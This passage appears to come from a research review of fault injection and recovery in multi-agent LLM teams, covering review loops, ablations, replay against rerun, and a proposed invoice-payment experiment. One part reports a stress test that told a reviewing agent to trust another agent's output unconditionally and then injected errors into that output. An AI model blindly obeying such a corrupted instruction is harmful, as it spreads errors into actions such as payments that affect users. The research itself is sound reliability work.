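Jia and colleagues tested three teams with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 against 15 kinds of fault. When the researchers inserted an unworkable plan, a team with a review loop kept at least 89% of its normal successes, while MetaGPT, which works in a fixed sequence, kept as little as 44%. Each team worked on a different benchmark, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

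GPT-5 did worse than the less capable DeepSeek-V3 when the fault was in the instructions. The researchers told the reviewing agent to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then put errors in that output. The team kept 6% of its normal successes with GPT-5 and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more strictly. Both models are now old, but the test is worth repeating with newer ones because a restarted agent would receive the same bad instruction.

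Zhou and colleagues ran the same 100 tasks on three arrangements of agents, so their comparison is fairer. With injected faults, the two arrangements that had a single route for evidence succeeded in about 3% of runs. The third, which also sent the evidence directly to the final decision-maker, succeeded in 53%. Switching to this arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5%.

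The second route helped mainly because the injected faults did not affect it. In a follow-up test that extended a fault to every route, all 18 runs failed. The success rates may look low because some tasks required the expected supporting evidence as well as a correct answer.

### Removing one mechanism at a time

Researchers can test a combination of mechanisms by removing one and measuring what gets worse, a method called ablation. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, did this for a program that carries out agents' tool calls. The full version of the program combined permission checks, a log of actions, idempotency keys, a check of the outside service after a crash, and tamper-evident records. The outside service was simulated, and a separate log in it counted what had actually happened.

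| Version | Result after injected faults |
|---|---|
| Full version | No duplicated actions in 200 crash and replay tests |
| Each of three simpler versions | Duplicated actions in 117 of 200 |
| Without the log of actions and related features | No duplicates, but all 170 completed actions lacked a final record, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 tests instead of all 300 |
| Without the check after a crash | No duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 tests of a crash after the action |

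The keys seem to have prevented duplicates, but the program needed the log and the later check to determine what had happened. For the invoice team, a key could prevent a second payment, but the harness could still be unable to determine whether the first went through.

The full version completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When the researcher made its evidence storage fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it doesn't mark actions complete without evidence. The 7,513 tests on each of two operating systems reused 24 cases and replayed recorded model replies instead of running live agents. These tests are good evidence about the program's mechanisms but can't show how a team would recover from a false belief.

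Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test on teams, a smaller experiment with two kinds of protection. One resent lost messages and removed duplicates. The other checked whether evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if it wasn't. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, the first kind rescued 67.9% and the second the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Teams with both succeeded in every run. The faults closely matched what the protections could fix, so a perfect score is unlikely in ordinary use. When the fault also affected the newly fetched evidence, teams with a single route failed all 18 runs despite having both protections.

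None of these experiments removes scoped restart, replay, circuit breakers, escalation and shutdown one at a time from the same team.

### Full reruns compared with replay

Luan and colleagues come closest to comparing whole recovery methods. They collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from three agent teams, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tried to repair each one.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
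|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again after the team reviews its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to a random step, then continue live | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, then continue with advice about the problem | 1 | 20.1% |

The guided replay did much better despite having only one attempt. Replay alone doesn't explain the gain, because replaying from a random step repaired few failures. The experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing a better step from the benefit of giving advice about the problem.

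It also doesn't show that plain replay is better than a full rerun. If every rerun had the same chance of success on a given task, three attempts could repair at most three times as many failures as one. A single rerun would then have repaired between 2.3% and 6.9% of failures, and the random replay's 3.7% falls within that range.

One attempt with guided replay may also use more compute than one rerun, because a model has to examine each step for signs of trouble. The main comparison counts attempts rather than total compute, and it measures task success but not outside effects.

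### How rarely recovery gets tested

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. The survey found much more work on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

The survey also sets a high standard for recovery. An agent should be able to reverse a bad stored item and any conclusions and decisions based on it. The survey includes a pilot evaluation method that scores such changes in stored information instead of only the final answer.

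The survey covers a selected part of the literature, so it shows where researchers have worked but not how often recovery fails in practice. Other evidence also suggests that developers offer recovery features without much public testing. Google, LangChain, OpenAI and Anthropic all provide ways to handle failed tool calls, but in October 2026 Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of them. Khan tested agent frameworks and found recovery behaviour that differed from the documentation.

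### A comparison at equal cost

No published experiment appears to compare same-context retry, clean restart, scoped restart and replay under the same budget while counting outside effects. The invoice team would be a good test case because ordinary code can check the result.

The researchers would give the team a simulated bank whose records the agents can't change. They would inject one fault into each run and save the complete state of the team and the bank when the fault was detected. Each recovery method would then start from an identical copy of that state and receive the same notice that something was wrong.

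| Method | How the team continues |
|---|---|
| Same-context retry | Every agent keeps its context and receives the notice |
| Clean restart | Every agent starts again with only the original task and the notice |
| Scoped restart | Agents that have used the bad item restart from accepted records, and the others continue |
| Replay | The harness uses the log to rebuild the team's state just before the fault, adds the notice and continues live |

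The bank's records would stay as they were at detection under all four methods.

Each of the four methods would have the same deadline and the same budget for model calls, tools and storage. The budget would also have to cover finding the affected agents, and any money left over could go toward further attempts.

The faults should include a lost bank reply, a malformed tool result, a swapped digit, a missing line in a handoff and a bad brief for the checker. Some should disappear after one attempt, and others, such as a blurred scan, should persist. The researchers should count safe stops, such as passing an unreadable invoice to a clerk, separately from completed payments.

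Half of the runs should use idempotency keys and check the bank before paying again. Otherwise a method might look safer only because its payment tool was better. A second round should leave out the notice, so each team must detect the fault itself.

The main result would be the share of runs in which the supplier receives 4,900 exactly once and nothing still in use depends on a wrong amount. The researchers should also report the other measures and include runs without faults to count unnecessary restarts. If each method handled different invoices, they would need about 290 per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%. Using the same invoices for all four methods would usually require fewer. The invoices should differ from one another, because repeating a few cases hundreds of times gives little evidence of how a method would handle new ones.

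The researchers should also test scoped restart with some links missing from the lineage records, to find out when a clean restart is worth the extra work.
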